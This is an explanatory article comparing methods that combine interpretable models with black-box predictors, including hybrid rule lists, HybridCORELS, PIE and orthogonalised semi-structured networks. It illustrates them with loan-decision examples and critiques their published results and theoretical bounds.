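| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% |

With α at 10, the bank effectively trains the black box on only the 400 cases. With α at 1, the other 600 still help the black box learn general patterns, such as how income relates to repayment, even though the bank will never use it for cases like them.

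Ferry and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 10 at five levels of transparency. With AdaBoost as the black box, an α of 2 improved test accuracy on the cases the black box decided in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain for any α was 2.27 percentage points, at a minimum transparency of 0.95. At that level the black box decided only about one case in twenty, so the whole system gained about 0.1 points. At low transparency the gains were modest because the black box already handled most of the data. At very high transparency, strong specialisation sometimes led to overfitting. The researchers used an α of 1 in their later comparisons.

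### One list, several hybrids

A bank that trains a single hybrid must choose one level of transparency. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, proposed a *companion rule list*, which postpones that choice. It adds rules to an already trained black box and orders them so that accuracy falls down the list. At each rule, the user can accept the rule's prediction or use the black box's instead.

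In one customer credit illustration, a single rule explains 40% of cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Two rules explain 70% and lower it by 0.3 points, while the full list explains every case and lowers it by 2.8 points. For 1,000 applications, the first rule would add two errors and the second would add one more. Explaining the last 300 decisions would add another 25, so a bank would probably stop after the second rule.

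The same list therefore contains several hybrids, one for each place where the black box can take over. Training has to make all of them good at once, because nobody knows in advance which one a user will want. Pan and colleagues maximise the area under the accuracy-transparency curve, less a penalty for each rule:

area = ½ Σₘ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁)(Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁)

Tₘ is the transparency of the first m rules and Aₘ is the accuracy of the whole system when it uses them. A₀ is the accuracy of the black box alone, and T₀ is 0. If the black box in the credit example were right 85% of the time, the four accuracies would be 85.0%, 84.8%, 84.7% and 82.2%, and the area would be 0.844. This area is the average accuracy for a user who is equally likely to want any level of transparency. A poor rule at the end of the list does little harm under this objective, since users can stop before they reach it.

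The search resembles the one for hybrid rule sets. It starts with three rules, then adds, removes, swaps or replaces one at each step, for 50,000 steps in the experiments. Pan and colleagues also paired black boxes with rule lists that CORELS and another method had trained independently. These pairs had a worse trade-off than the companion lists because independent training ignores which cases the black box gets right.

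In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) want explanations to be *sufficient*, so that everyone who meets the stated conditions gets the same decision. Letting users choose case by case can break this requirement. If an officer uses the rule for one applicant and the black box for another covered by the same rule, one may get a loan and the other a refusal. The rule wouldn't explain that difference, which comes from the officer's choice. The bank can avoid this by picking one stopping point for all applicants.

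### Different runs, different transparency

Companion lists and hybrid rule sets both rely on a random search, so two runs with identical settings can produce different rules. To measure the effect, Ferry and colleagues trained hybrid rule sets with 20 different rewards for transparency and repeated the runs. A higher reward did not reliably produce higher transparency. On Adult Income, the census data that Wang and Lin also used, transparency jumped from 0 to 0.5 at a reward of around 0.01, so a bank that wanted a transparency of 0.25 might find no reward that reliably produced it.

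Companion lists offer several levels of transparency per run, but these levels changed with the random seed. The researchers trained lists with ten seeds on each of two datasets. On COMPAS, a user who wanted a transparency of at least 0.5 had to accept about 0.75 in half the runs. On Adult Income, a user who wanted at least 0.25 had to accept 0.5 in half the runs. In the credit example, such a jump could mean accepting the 25 additional errors because no earlier stopping point covered enough applicants.

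### An exhaustive search with a minimum transparency

HybridCORELS, Ferry and colleagues' own method, replaces the random search with an exhaustive one and lets the user set a minimum transparency. It extends CORELS, the algorithm that found the short rule list for predicting rearrest, and has a version for each training order.

The search begins with an empty list, tries every candidate as the first rule, then every remaining candidate as the second, and so on. With 300 candidates there are about 7.9 billion ordered lists of four rules, so the algorithm needs a way to discard many of them at once. For each partial list, it calculates a value that no longer list starting with the same rules can beat:

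lower bound = (errors so far + unavoidable errors) / n + λ × (number of rules + 1)

The errors so far are the rules' mistakes on the cases they cover. Unavoidable errors come from remaining cases with identical records but different outcomes. If three applicants have the same entries in every column and only two repaid, any model gets at least one wrong. The last term is the penalty for the number of rules, and it counts one extra because any longer list has at least one more rule.

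Suppose the best list so far has an objective of 0.150, and the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.005. Another list has three rules that make 100 errors on the cases they cover, and 35 more errors are unavoidable among the rest of the 1,000 cases. Any longer list that starts with these three rules has at least four rules, so its objective is at least 0.135 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.155. Since this is higher than 0.150, the algorithm can discard all of these longer lists without training or testing them.

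When the black box comes first, the search minimises

(rule errors + black-box errors on the remaining cases) / n + λ × number of rules + β × (1 − transparency)

subject to

transparency on the training data ≥ the minimum the user has set

The coefficient β is so small that it only breaks ties between equally accurate lists of the same length. The minimum coverage is a hard constraint, which the algorithm checks before it accepts a list as the new best. It rejects any list that covers too few cases, however accurate, whereas with a reward for transparency, higher accuracy could make up for the missing coverage. The check leaves the lower bound valid, so pruning still cannot discard the best list that meets the minimum.

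If the search finishes, it proves that no other list built from the candidate rules does better on this objective with this black box. If it reaches a time or memory limit first, it can return the best list so far, but without the proof. The proof covers only the training data, but in the tests, transparency on new cases was very close to transparency on the training data.

Control over the share of readable decisions does not settle who gets one. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* retrained hybrid rule sets, companion lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on 1,000 random resamples of the training data for each setting. It then grouped the models by transparency, kept those of nearly equal accuracy, and calculated for each person

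arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |share of models whose rules cover the person − ½|

The arbitrariness is 0.2 if the rules cover an applicant in 90% of the models, and 1 if they cover the applicant in half of them, when getting a readable reason depends on chance. All four methods produced much more arbitrariness at medium transparency than when transparency was near 0 or 1.

Part of that pattern is arithmetic, since average arbitrariness cannot exceed 0.1 if every model covers 95% of people, but can be anywhere from 0 to 1 if every model covers 50%. The high values at middle coverage are still a real finding, because the arithmetic allows them but does not require them. An exhaustive search does not remove them because they come from changes in the data as well as from the search.

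### Which cases should the rules leave behind?

When the rules come first, the search cannot count the black box's errors because there is no black box yet. HybridCORELS counts only the unavoidable errors among the remaining cases, which amounts to assuming that the black box will get everything else right:

(rule errors + unavoidable errors on the remaining cases) / n + λ × number of rules + β × (1 − transparency)

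Under this assumption, an extra rule never reduces errors and always adds to the penalty, so the search extends a list only to reach the minimum transparency. If the bank sets that minimum at 0.5, it will get a list that covers about half the applicants, even if the rules could cover 70% without loss of accuracy. The bank has to run the search with several minimums to find that out. The proof of optimality is also weaker in this order, because it covers the complete system only if the black box performs as well as assumed.

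Ferry and colleagues tested a variant that does not count the unavoidable errors. It minimises the rules' error rate on the cases they cover and ignores the remaining cases. The table compares two models for ACS Employment, American census data for predicting whether a person has a job.

| | Unavoidable errors counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy of the black box on its own cases | 71.9% | 60.4% |
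| Accuracy of the whole system | 73.7% | 71.7% |

These figures put the rules' accuracy at about 74.1% in the first model and 74.5% in the second. The variant gained 0.4 points on the rules' cases by handing the black box people whose records did not determine the answer. No black box could tell these people apart either, so the black box's accuracy fell by 11.5 points. It makes more sense for the rules to decide such cases, since their guesses are no worse than the black box's and readers can see how they were made.

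### Can the theory show a best transparency?

Ferry and colleagues also proved a bound on how badly a trained hybrid can do on new cases. They concluded from it that there is a "sweet spot" for transparency, where a hybrid could predict better than the black box alone.

The bound assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, one that is never wrong about anybody in the population. Let C be the transparency, M the number of training cases, S the number of models in the simple class and K the number in the complex class. For a region Ω fixed in advance, the trained hybrid satisfies

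P(error on new cases > ε) ≤ (1 − K)·C^M + (1 − S)·(1 − C)^M + K·[(1 − C)·e^(−ε) + C]^M + S·[C·e^(−ε) + 1 − C]^M

The chance that the hybrid's error rate exceeds ε depends on how many models each component could be chosen from and how many training cases it receives. The term with K is large when the class of black boxes is large or when the black box receives few cases. The last term behaves the same way for the rules. The terms with C^M and (1 − C)^M account for samples in which one component receives no training cases. If training must also choose the region, the right-hand side becomes a sum over every possible region.

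The bound assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, which is not true for loan data because no model can predict repayment perfectly. Even where a perfect hybrid does exist, the bound cannot support the idea of a sweet spot.

At a transparency of 0, the right-hand side becomes 1 + K·e^(−εM). This is above 1, and no probability exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the same happens at a transparency of 1, with S in place of K. To find the best transparency, they calculate the area under the bound for all values of ε between 0 and 1. The area is smallest at a transparency somewhere between the two extremes.

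The left end of that curve, where the rules decide no cases, does not represent a black box alone. The rules' accuracy has no effect there, but the proof still adds 1 to the bound because no data have tested the rules. If a perfect black box exists, the standard bound for using it alone is K·e^(−εM), without the added 1.

The hybrid's bound is never lower than the standard bound, K·e^(−εM), as long as the standard bound is informative (below 1). With probability C^M, every training case falls in the rules' region, and the proof sets the chance of failure to 1. Otherwise, the black box is tested on at most M cases, and its term is at least K·e^(−εM). The hybrid's bound is a weighted average of these two terms, so it is also at least K·e^(−εM).

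With a million possible black boxes, a thousand possible rule lists, 1,000 training cases and an ε of 0.05, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the black box alone and about 0.003 for a hybrid with a transparency of 0.6. The comparison could favour the hybrid only if some hybrid were perfect and no black box in the class were, which is unlikely when the black box is flexible enough to reproduce a few rules.

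The area is also a doubtful measure. In Ferry and colleagues' numerical example, the simple class contains about 3 × 10¹⁸ decision trees, and the bound exceeds that number when ε is near 0. The bound is informative only where it is below 1, and that region adds at most 1 to the area, so almost all of the area comes from values that have no meaning as probabilities. The position of the sweet spot also depends only on the sizes of the two classes and the training set, so it would be the same whether rules predict the data well or badly.

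A small example in the same paper is a better argument for hybrids. A complex model colours each of 36 squares separately, which allows 2³⁶ colourings. A hybrid treats the 16 squares in the middle as four larger blocks, which leaves 2²⁴. By the standard bound, 559 training cases are enough to be 95% sure of an error below 5% with the complex model, and 393 are enough with the hybrid. The hybrid needs fewer because it has fewer possible colourings that could fit chance patterns. The theorem does not reflect this advantage because it counts all K complex models, although the hybrid uses its black box only outside the middle. The advantage also exists only if the true pattern in the middle consists of those blocks. If it doesn't, the hybrid makes errors that no amount of data can remove.

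Ferry and colleagues call the bound loose and advise practitioners to take the sweet spot "with a grain of salt" and look for the best transparency by experiment. In their 2023 abstract, they stated that sending cases to an interpretable model "implicitly acts as regularization", meaning that it limits overfitting. In the 2024 journal version, they say only that the bound "suggests" it can.

### Tests on three datasets

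The experiments compared both versions of HybridCORELS with hybrid rule sets and companion lists on three datasets: COMPAS (6,150 defendants), Adult Income (48,842 people), and ACS Employment (203,358 people in Texas). The COMPAS task was again to predict reoffending within two years.

Ferry and colleagues gave all four methods the same 230 to 300 candidate rules, each with one or two conditions, so that differences in the results would come from the searches. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. The black boxes were AdaBoost, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They ran HybridCORELS with 12 minimums from 0.1 to 0.975 and allowed each search up to an hour. Because the researchers chose the models before seeing the test data, the results should be less optimistic than Wang's earlier figures.

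On Adult Income and ACS Employment, hybrids reached a transparency of about 0.7 with the same accuracy as the black box alone, whichever black box they used. In Wang and Lin's results on the census data, accuracy had stayed nearly flat only up to a transparency of about 0.5. HybridCORELS matched or beat the older methods except on ACS Employment at transparencies above 0.85, where the version that trains the rules first did worse.

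The paper prints one model from each method for the same split of ACS Employment, all with AdaBoost as the black box.

| Method | Rules | Transparency | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The researchers picked these four for having the highest test accuracy at transparencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so they are illustrations rather than a fair ranking. With about 40,000 people in the test set, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points. The hybrid rule set is clearly behind, while the other three are hard to separate. The shortest of those three reads:

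```
if high age and female                       -> not employed
else if husband or wife, and no disability   -> employed
else if high age and native                  -> not employed
else if reference person, and no disability  -> employed
else                                         -> AdaBoost
```

Anyone can check what this list predicts for a married couple who are both in the highest age group and have no disability. The first rule predicts that the wife has no job, and the second predicts that the husband has one. An employer or a lender might not be allowed to use such a rule, but readers of the list can at least see it. The companion list contains all four of these rules, and the rules-first list contains three of them and a close variant of the fourth, which suggests that different searches found much the same easy cases.

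On COMPAS, the rules-first version did better than the black box alone at medium transparency. In one example, three rules are applied before a random forest. Two predict no new offence for people aged 30 or over, one covering those with no prior crimes and the other those with one to three. The third predicts a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes. The system had a transparency of 42.7% and classified 68.1% of the test cases correctly.

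This is the best evidence that a hybrid can be more accurate than its black box, but it comes from a single dataset, COMPAS. The test set had about 1,230 people, so the standard error for one split is about 1.3 points. The gain was consistent across the COMPAS experiments, which makes pure luck less likely. However, very simple models also do well on this dataset. The three-rule list from CORELS matched the proprietary COMPAS score without a black box behind it, so a court would want to know whether the hybrid also beats a fully readable list.

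The gain appeared mainly when the rules were trained first, and Ferry and colleagues leave the reason to future research. One possible reason is that black boxes look too accurate on their own training cases, a problem Heile and colleagues described. Rules trained first are never compared with those inflated results.

The evidence does not favour one order for every bank. A bank that has already built or bought a black box has to train the rules second. A bank that can train both has some reason to try training the rules first if it wants medium transparency, with α at 1 or 2, and the black box first if it wants rules to decide nearly every case. Either way, it would have to test several levels of transparency, because accuracy started to fall at about 0.7 on two datasets and nobody can calculate that point in advance for another.

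### Faster searches and joint training

An exhaustive search can take too long when there are many candidate rules. Frost and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead. At each step it adds the rule with the lowest share of mistakes among the cases not yet covered, provided the rule covers enough of them. It stops when the list reaches the required coverage. They prove that if some list of k rules covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of those, the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b.

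They point out that their theorem bounds both accuracy and coverage, whereas Ferry and colleagues' bounds only accuracy. Their guarantee is loose, though. If the best list for the bank has three rules, covers 60% of applicants and is wrong about 5% of them, the algorithm may return 12 rules that cover 30% and are wrong about 20% of them. Each of the 12 rules may also be longer than the original three, because the algorithm may combine up to k of the original conditions in each rule.

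It did much better than the guarantee in a test on mammograms. Three rules covered 63% of the test cases, and the system was 79% accurate, within one point of the neural network alone. The algorithm doesn't use the black box's predictions, so the bank could train the two parts in either order. But like the variant of HybridCORELS that ignored unavoidable errors, it accounts only for the rules' own mistakes and could leave the black box with cases that no model can predict.

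Training both parts at once could in theory produce the best combination. Ferry and colleagues left this for later because it requires a single framework for both components, and the bank could no longer plug in any black box it liked. *MoRE-LLM* (2025) does some of the training jointly. It first trains a black box without constraints, then adjusts the black box and a separate gate together so that rules replace the black box on as many cases as possible while the system keeps the black box's original performance. It then looks for new rules for the remaining cases and repeats the process. A large language model is used during training but not in the finished system. Because the method starts from a trained black box and proceeds in rounds, it lacks the proof Ferry and colleagues hope for, that the combination is the best overall.

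*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) trains the gate last, after the readable model and the black box. The gate is a small classifier that estimates from a case's features, before either model runs, whether the readable model would do well enough. A separate set of cases is then used to calibrate how readily the gate sends cases to the readable model. The method guarantees a limit on the share of cases sent to the readable model on which quality falls by more than a chosen amount, even if the gate's estimates are poor. The guarantee requires new cases to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, so a bank could not rely on it when a recession changes who applies.

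Both of these newer systems use a separate trained model as the gate, so the bank would also have to explain why the gate sent an applicant to the rules, which it wouldn't have to do with a rule list. It can explain this only if the gate is readable too.

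## Can the interpretable model guide or correct the black box instead of replacing it?

A hybrid model provides almost no explanation for the cases its rules do not cover. In other designs, the interpretable model can affect every decision, either by guiding the black box during training or by producing a score that the black box then adjusts.

### Training the black box to agree

A surrogate imitates a finished black box. Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, reverse this and train the black box to imitate the readable model. In *pre-hoc explainability*, the readable model comes first and the black box pays a penalty for departing from it. The loss is

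L = L_BCE + λ₁ D_JS + λ₂ L₂

L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions, and L₂ penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions p and q:

D_JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 when the models agree and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

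Suppose the readable model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, the black box gives 60%, and the applicant defaults. The divergence is 0.046. If λ₁ is 1, copying the readable model's estimate would remove a penalty of 0.046 but raise the cross-entropy from 0.51 to 1.20, so the loss is lower if the black box keeps its own estimate. When Acun and Nasraoui write the loss out in full, however, they leave out the average m and compare the two predictions directly. This gives a different measure, which has no upper limit and is about four times as large for this applicant, counting both outcomes. A bank that copied λ₁ from the paper would need to know which version produced the results.

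In *co-hoc explainability*, analysts train the black box and the interpretable model together. The loss includes a cross-entropy term and a parameter penalty for the interpretable model, so training moves each model towards the other.

Acun and Nasraoui tested both methods on two sets of film ratings and on FICO's data on 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. The readable model was a sparse logistic regression, and the black box was a factorization machine, which learns hidden factors for how inputs interact. They measured fidelity as an AUC too, meaning the chance that the black box gives a higher score to a case the regression labels positive than to one the regression labels negative. A fidelity of 0.86 therefore does not mean 86% agreement.

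| | 100,000 ratings: AUC | Fidelity | 1 million ratings: AUC | Fidelity | Credit: AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 0.766 | – | 0.788 | – | 0.762 | – |
| Black box, no penalty | 0.778 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.888 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Pre-hoc black box | 0.780 | 0.909 | 0.803 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.845 |
| Co-hoc black box | 0.782 | 0.919 | 0.804 | 0.948 | 0.774 | 0.857 |

Fidelity rose by five to nine points, while AUC moved by less than half a point in either direction. A stronger penalty, with λ₁ set to 1, raised pre-hoc fidelity on the million ratings to 0.986 but lowered AUC to 0.790. This cut the black box's lead over the regression from two points to 0.1, so the regression would have served almost as well. Rudin's dilemma therefore also arises when the black box is trained to match the interpretable model.

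The credit results are weaker evidence. The test set had only about 1,046 applications, too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.770 from one of 0.774. Setting λ₁ to 0.01 should barely affect training, yet the AUC was 0.759, further from the unpenalised 0.770 than either method's result in the table. This suggests that chance or other settings mattered more than the penalty.

In both methods, the explanation only approximates the decision process. When an application arrives, the black box computes the score and the regression only supplies the reasons, as a surrogate would. The bank does not, however, have to run a method like LIME for each applicant. An earlier method, ExpO, from *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019), trained black boxes so that post-hoc explanations would fit them better, but it still required computing those explanations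 afterwards.

### Building rules into a neural network

Rules can also guide a network from inside. In the position paper *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Garouani, Mothe and colleagues recommend *symbolic knowledge injection*, which builds if-then rules into a network before it learns from data. They put rules into the first layer of a three-layer network, then trained it as usual.

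One test used the census income data, with rules taken from a decision tree. A typical rule predicted a high income for well-educated people married to a civilian spouse. The other test used 3,190 DNA sequences, in which the network had to find the boundaries between the stretches that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. Human experts wrote the rules for that task. In the table, "ample" means 70% of the data went into training, and "scarce" means 30%.

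| Training data | Rules | Census accuracy | DNA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | None | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| Ample | Correct | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| Ample | Wrong | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| Scarce | None | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| Scarce | Correct | 85.07% | 93.04% |

With ample data, correct rules raised accuracy by about 0.3 points, which could be chance. With scarce data, they raised it by 1.4 points on each task, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy lost on the census data and half on the DNA data. A bank with few past loans might therefore gain from its officers' rules of thumb.

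Garouani and colleagues also argue that injection removes the need for explicit explanations, because users can trust the network to follow the rules consistently. The experiment does not establish this. Wrong rules lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 2.0 points, so the network probably learned to override many of them, and it could override correct rules in the same way. The researchers report the network's accuracy but not how often it followed the rules. They also ran SHAP on the census network to find out which inputs mattered, and found that the network gave more weight to inputs that appeared in the rules, such as capital gains and education.

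An injected rule influences the network's decision process but doesn't describe it. If the bank needs to refuse every applicant with three or more missed payments, it has to put that rule in front of the network, as a hybrid model does.

### Letting the black box correct a readable score

In an additive design, the readable model still does part of the work when the application arrives. The simplest version trains a readable model, subtracts its predictions from the true outcomes, and trains a black box on what is left over, the *residuals*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, train the two parts in alternation instead:

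f(x) = π₁(x₁) + π₂(x₂) + … + κ(x)

Each π is a curve for one input, and κ is an ensemble of boosted trees that takes all the inputs. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the curves while holding the trees fixed, then adds a small tree fitted to the remaining error. One penalty removes inputs from the readable part, and another keeps the trees' contribution small.

In the paper's example, a model predicts that someone earns 150,000 dollars. A doctorate contributes 40,000, a computer science degree 80,000 and a job in California 20,000. The black box adds 10,000 for the way these facts combine. The readable share of this prediction is 140,000 out of 150,000, or 93%.

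Such a share is easy to compute but depends on arbitrary choices. In the bank's points card, an applicant earned 62 points and the black box subtracted 15, leaving 47. Dividing 62 by 47 gives 132%, which makes no sense as a share. Ignoring signs gives 62 / (62 + 15), or 81%. But if the bank gave everyone 100 extra points and raised the pass mark by 100, that figure would rise to 92% even though every decision stayed the same.

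Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the readable share over a whole dataset:

π-score = R² of the readable part / R² of the whole model

Here R² measures fit to the true outcomes. On one energy dataset, the whole model had an R² of 0.552 and the readable part alone had 0.109, giving a π-score of about 0.2.

Neither figure shows how often the black box changes a decision. An adjustment of one point reverses the outcome for an applicant just above the pass mark, while an adjustment of 15 may not affect the outcome for someone with 90 points. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a more direct measure for a related kind of model, in which an opaque channel supplements named concepts. Its *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of predictions that stay the same when the opaque channel is removed. If 920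 of the bank's 1,000 applicants would get the same answer from the points card alone, the score is 0.92. By a standard inequality, the chance that an estimate from 1,000 independent cases is off by 0.05 or more is at most 1.3%. This score is probably the most useful of the three numbers for a lender.

Wang and colleagues tested PIE on eight datasets. The table covers four of them and gives the share of variation each model left unexplained, so lower is better.

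| Data | XGBoost | PIE | Additive model trained alone | PIE's readable part alone | π-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.672 | 0.682 |
| Energy | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.196 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.107 | 0.895 |
| Crime | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.778 | 0.235 |

PIE predicted almost as well as XGBoost on most of the eight datasets. Limiting the readable part to eight inputs barely changed the error. The π-score stayed the same on three datasets and rose on one, but it fell on the other four, where the trees contributed more to the predictions.

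They also asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand. A PIE model with six readable items and a black-box share of 10% scored almost as high as a linear model with seven items, and higher than one with 14. Ratings fell when the black-box share was 40%, and some students called that model "vague and not as trustworthy". The survey only collected ratings, so it does not show whether the students understood the models.

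An additive explanation is part of the decision process, because the program actually adds 40,000 to its prediction for the doctorate. But every prediction also includes a number that nobody can account for, so no applicant gets a complete reason.

### How the black box can absorb the readable part

The crime data show a more serious problem. An additive model, which uses only readable curves, left just 9% of the variation unexplained when trained alone, but the curves inside PIE left 78% unexplained. This doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' explanation that low π-scores occur on datasets where readable models do badly. Apparently the trees fit effects that the curves could have captured. Boosted trees can learn the effects of single inputs as well as combinations, and the penalties only discourage them from learning the single-input effects.

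Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, explain why this can happen whenever the flexible part sees the same inputs as the readable part. For any number c,

w·x + d(x) = (w + c)·x + [d(x) − c·x]

Here w is the readable coefficient of an input x, and d is a neural network. The two sides give the same prediction for everyone, so their errors are identical and training does not favor either one.

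Suppose a points card gives 60 points plus 1 for each missed payment, and a network adjusts the result.

| Missed payments | Card | Network | Total | Card, rewritten | Network, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | +2 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 1 | 61 | −7 | 54 | 56 | −2 |
| 2 | 62 | −12 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| 3 | 63 | −13 | 50 | 48 | +2 |

An officer who read the original card would conclude that missing a payment helps an applicant. The rewritten card subtracts 4 points for each missed payment, and the totals are the same. The contributions on the original card record exactly what the program added, but they would mislead an officer because the network cancels them out.

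### Forcing the two parts apart

Rügamer and colleagues remove the ambiguity by making the network *orthogonal* to the readable inputs, which means that its output contains no linear trend in any of them. In matrix form, the predictions become

Xw + (I − P)Uγ

X holds the readable inputs for all cases, and Uγ is the network's output. The projection P extracts the part of that output that a linear regression on X could reproduce, and I − P removes it. In the table, the network's original adjustments fall by 5 points per missed payment. Removing that trend leaves +2, −2, −2 and +2, so the coefficient on the card must account for the whole linear effect.

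They tested this on 20 simulated datasets for each type of outcome, with 1,500 cases and ten inputs each. Every input had a linear effect and a curved effect, and the product of all ten added an interaction. The network received all ten inputs but did not take over the effects that belonged to the readable part. The estimated curves matched the true ones except in a very noisy setting. In the same design, a network that receives only photographs or text skips the projection, so it could still take over part of a readable input's effect. For example, a photograph of a flat may show how many beds it has even if the number of beds is also a readable input.

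*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes other problems with orthogonalising during training. Networks usually learn from small batches of cases. If the bank had 64 readable inputs and batches of 32 applicants, a linear regression on those inputs could reproduce any output on a batch exactly, so the projection would reduce the network's contribution to zero. It also makes an applicant's score depend on who else is in the batch, unless the bank switches the projection off after training.

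Rügamer's remedy is to train both parts without any constraint and separate them afterwards. The analyst regresses the network's output on the readable inputs over the whole dataset, adds the resulting coefficients to the readable part, and subtracts the same trend from the network. This step turns the original card in the table into the rewritten one. It leaves every prediction unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. If there are more readable inputs than cases, however, the regression assigns all of the network's output to the readable part, and the split is meaningless.

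After the separation, the readable part is exactly the linear regression that best fits the whole system's scores. Regressing the totals of 62, 54, 50 and 50 on missed payments gives 60 minus 4 per missed payment, the same as the rewritten card. The new coefficients therefore mean no more than those of a global surrogate, which the bank could compute for any black box, whether or not it had trained a points card.

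The separated model improves on an ordinary surrogate by keeping the remainder as part of the score. An officer can tell an applicant with three missed payments that 48 points came from the card and 2 from the network, and the two add up exactly to the score. But "4 points less for each missed payment" is only the average trend. For an applicant with two missed payments, a third would not change the total.

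## Does showing which inputs were used explain the prediction?

A selector limits which inputs the black box receives but leaves every decision to it, so the bank can tell a refused applicant which inputs the ensemble did not receive. This explains less than it seems to when the selector is itself a trained network, because its choice of inputs can convey information that the selected inputs do not contain.

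### Selecting first, predicting second

With s as the selector and b as the black box, the system computes

f(x) = b(m ⊙ x), where m = s(x)

Here m is a *mask*, a list with a 1 or a 0 for every input, and ⊙ keeps the inputs marked 1 and blanks out the others. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40,000, debts of 9,000, two missed payments and the postcode 1010. With the mask (1, 1, 1, 0), the ensemble receives 40,000, 9,000, 2 and a blank. The blank should be a value that no real input can take. If it were 0, the ensemble would receive the same value for an applicant with no missed payments as for one whose payment record the selector had blanked out.

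In a text, the inputs are words, and researchers call the selected words a *rationale*. In a picture, they are pixels or square patches. The mask usually differs from case to case, and training looks for a selector and a predictor that together minimise

prediction error + λ × number of inputs selected

A larger λ (lambda) gives shorter selections.

### Why a yes-or-no choice is hard to train

To train a neural network, a program calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. A mask blocks this calculation. If the selector keeps every input with a score above 0.5, raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the mask, so the calculation doesn't show whether keeping that input would have helped. Trying every mask is also infeasible, because a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them.

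One way around the problem is to sample. The selector gives each word a probability, the program draws a few masks at random, and training makes the masks with low cost more likely. This works, but the results depend heavily on the draws. The other way, the Gumbel-softmax method, temporarily allows values between 0 and 1:

mask entry = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

Here d is the score for keeping an input minus the score for dropping it, after some random noise is added, and τ (tau) is a temperature. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. If d is 0.4, the entry is 0.52 at the start, where small changes still matter, and 0.98 at the end, which is nearly a decision to keep the input. Their predictor receives the entry rounded to 0 or 1 throughout, and the program uses the unrounded value only to compute the next training step.

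Dai and Goebel also describe a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector learns which inputs matter only from the predictor's errors, while the predictor learns only from whichever inputs the selector passes to it.

### From beer reviews to FRESH

The design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They predicted the ratings that users of a beer website gave for appearance, smell and palate, using only a few words of each review. Their cost was

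squared error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches between selected and unselected words

Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting three scattered words adds 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so training favours phrases. The training data did not mark which words were relevant. The researchers checked the selector's choices on 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. The figure for an attention model, which gives every word a weight, was 80.6%.

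However, Lei and colleagues picked out reviews in which the ratings for different aspects diverged, because a model trained on all the reviews could be confused. Beers that look good tend to smell good, and the ratings had an average correlation of 63.5%. A bank whose applicants' incomes and debts move together can't select only those for whom the two diverge.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, based their method, L2X, on information theory. It looks for the selection S of k inputs that maximises the mutual information with the model's output Y:

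I(X_S; Y) = average of log [ p(x_S, y) / ( p(x_S) p(y) ) ]

Mutual information measures how much the selected inputs reduce uncertainty about the output, and it is 0 if they provide no information about the output. Nobody can calculate it directly for a complicated model, so L2X trains a second network to predict the model's output from the selected inputs, and trains the selector to choose inputs that make those predictions accurate.

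L2X chose ten words from each film review in a set averaging 231 words per review. Given only those ten words, the original model returned the same label as for the full review 90.8% of the time. People who read only the ten words agreed with the model's label 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews.

As published, L2X is a post-hoc method. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes L2X's selector and predictor as a pair trained to mimic a fixed classifier, which still uses the whole review to make the decision. The bank would have a selector in front of its predictor only if it replaced its ensemble with the pair.

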